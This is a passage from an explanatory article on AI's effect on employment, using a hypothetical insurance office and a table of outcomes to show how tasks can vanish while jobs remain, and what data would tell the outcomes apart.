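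The national jobs figures also show no sudden collapse. Unemployment was 4.1% in July and 4.0% in November 2026, although HRD America reported that hiring had stalled and payrolls had slipped by 6,000 in the November figures. Unemployment can stay low despite some job losses because the rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work. Dixon notes that the workforce was already shrinking in July.

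National figures are also too broad to rule out the decline among young workers. If young people in exposed occupations made up 2% of all workers, losing 16% of their jobs would reduce total employment by only about 0.3%, which growth elsewhere could easily offset.

### How tasks can disappear while jobs remain

In a hypothetical insurance office, ten clerks each work 40 hours a week and spend four of those hours copying details from claim forms. An AI service then takes over the copying, which frees 40 hours a week in total, the equivalent of one full-time job. All ten clerks could truthfully report task replacement to Ipsos, even if the number of jobs at the office stayed the same.

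The office still has ten employees at this point, and several things can happen next:

- *The clerks fill the time with other work.* They might call customers back sooner or check suspicious claims more carefully. The office has the same staff, the same hours and the same number of claims, but the service may be better.
- *The office processes more claims.* If the company attracts more customers, perhaps because lower costs let it cut its prices, the same ten clerks can handle the extra claims.
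- *The office hires more slowly.* When a clerk retires, the manager doesn't replace him. Nobody has lost a job to AI, but there is one less job for an applicant.
- *The manager dismisses a clerk.* Only in this case could someone tell Dixon that AI had cost them a job.

Dismissing one clerk is difficult because each clerk still has 36 hours of other work, and the manager must first move the dismissed clerk's remaining tasks to the other nine. Some of those tasks may also need a person. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that customers may want human contact and that institutions may need someone who is accountable, for example when the office rejects a claim.

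The example also assumes AI saves more time than surveys suggest, which is roughly 2% of all working hours. At that rate, ten clerks would save only eight hours a week between them, and 50 clerks would save the equivalent of one full-time job. Small savings spread over many people are easy to absorb, which probably explains much of the difference between the 20% in the March survey and the 3% in Dixon's.

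Payroll records also leave out work that a company stops giving to freelancers, but records from freelance platforms could show it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* report on freelance work, published with the platform Upwork in November 2026, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have an interest in how these results look, a concern that also applies to the data on ChatGPT messages.

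### Data that could tell the outcomes apart

A count of employees cannot distinguish the first two outcomes from each other, or the last two. Each outcome would look different in more detailed records.

| What happens after AI takes over the forms | Clerks after a year | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks fill the time with other work | 10 | Time records with fewer hours on forms, more on other tasks and the same total |
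| The office processes more claims | 10 | More completed claims per clerk |
| The manager does not replace a retiring clerk | 9 | Fewer hires and job advertisements, with no rise in dismissals |
| The manager dismisses a clerk | 9 | A dismissal, with the reason for it |

Researchers would also need data from similar offices that had not adopted AI, for comparison. The number of claims can rise after a storm, and a company may stop hiring because it expects a recession. Without the comparison, researchers could wrongly attribute either change to AI.

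One useful study would ask thousands of workers the two March questions and then track their jobs, hours and pay in official records, much as the Danish researchers did. Suppose 10% of workers normally leave or lose their jobs within a year, and 12% of those who report task replacement do. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 3,800 people in each group, but only about 144 people in the March survey reported task replacement. The study would also need employers' hiring records, because tracking people who already have jobs cannot show how many others were never hired.
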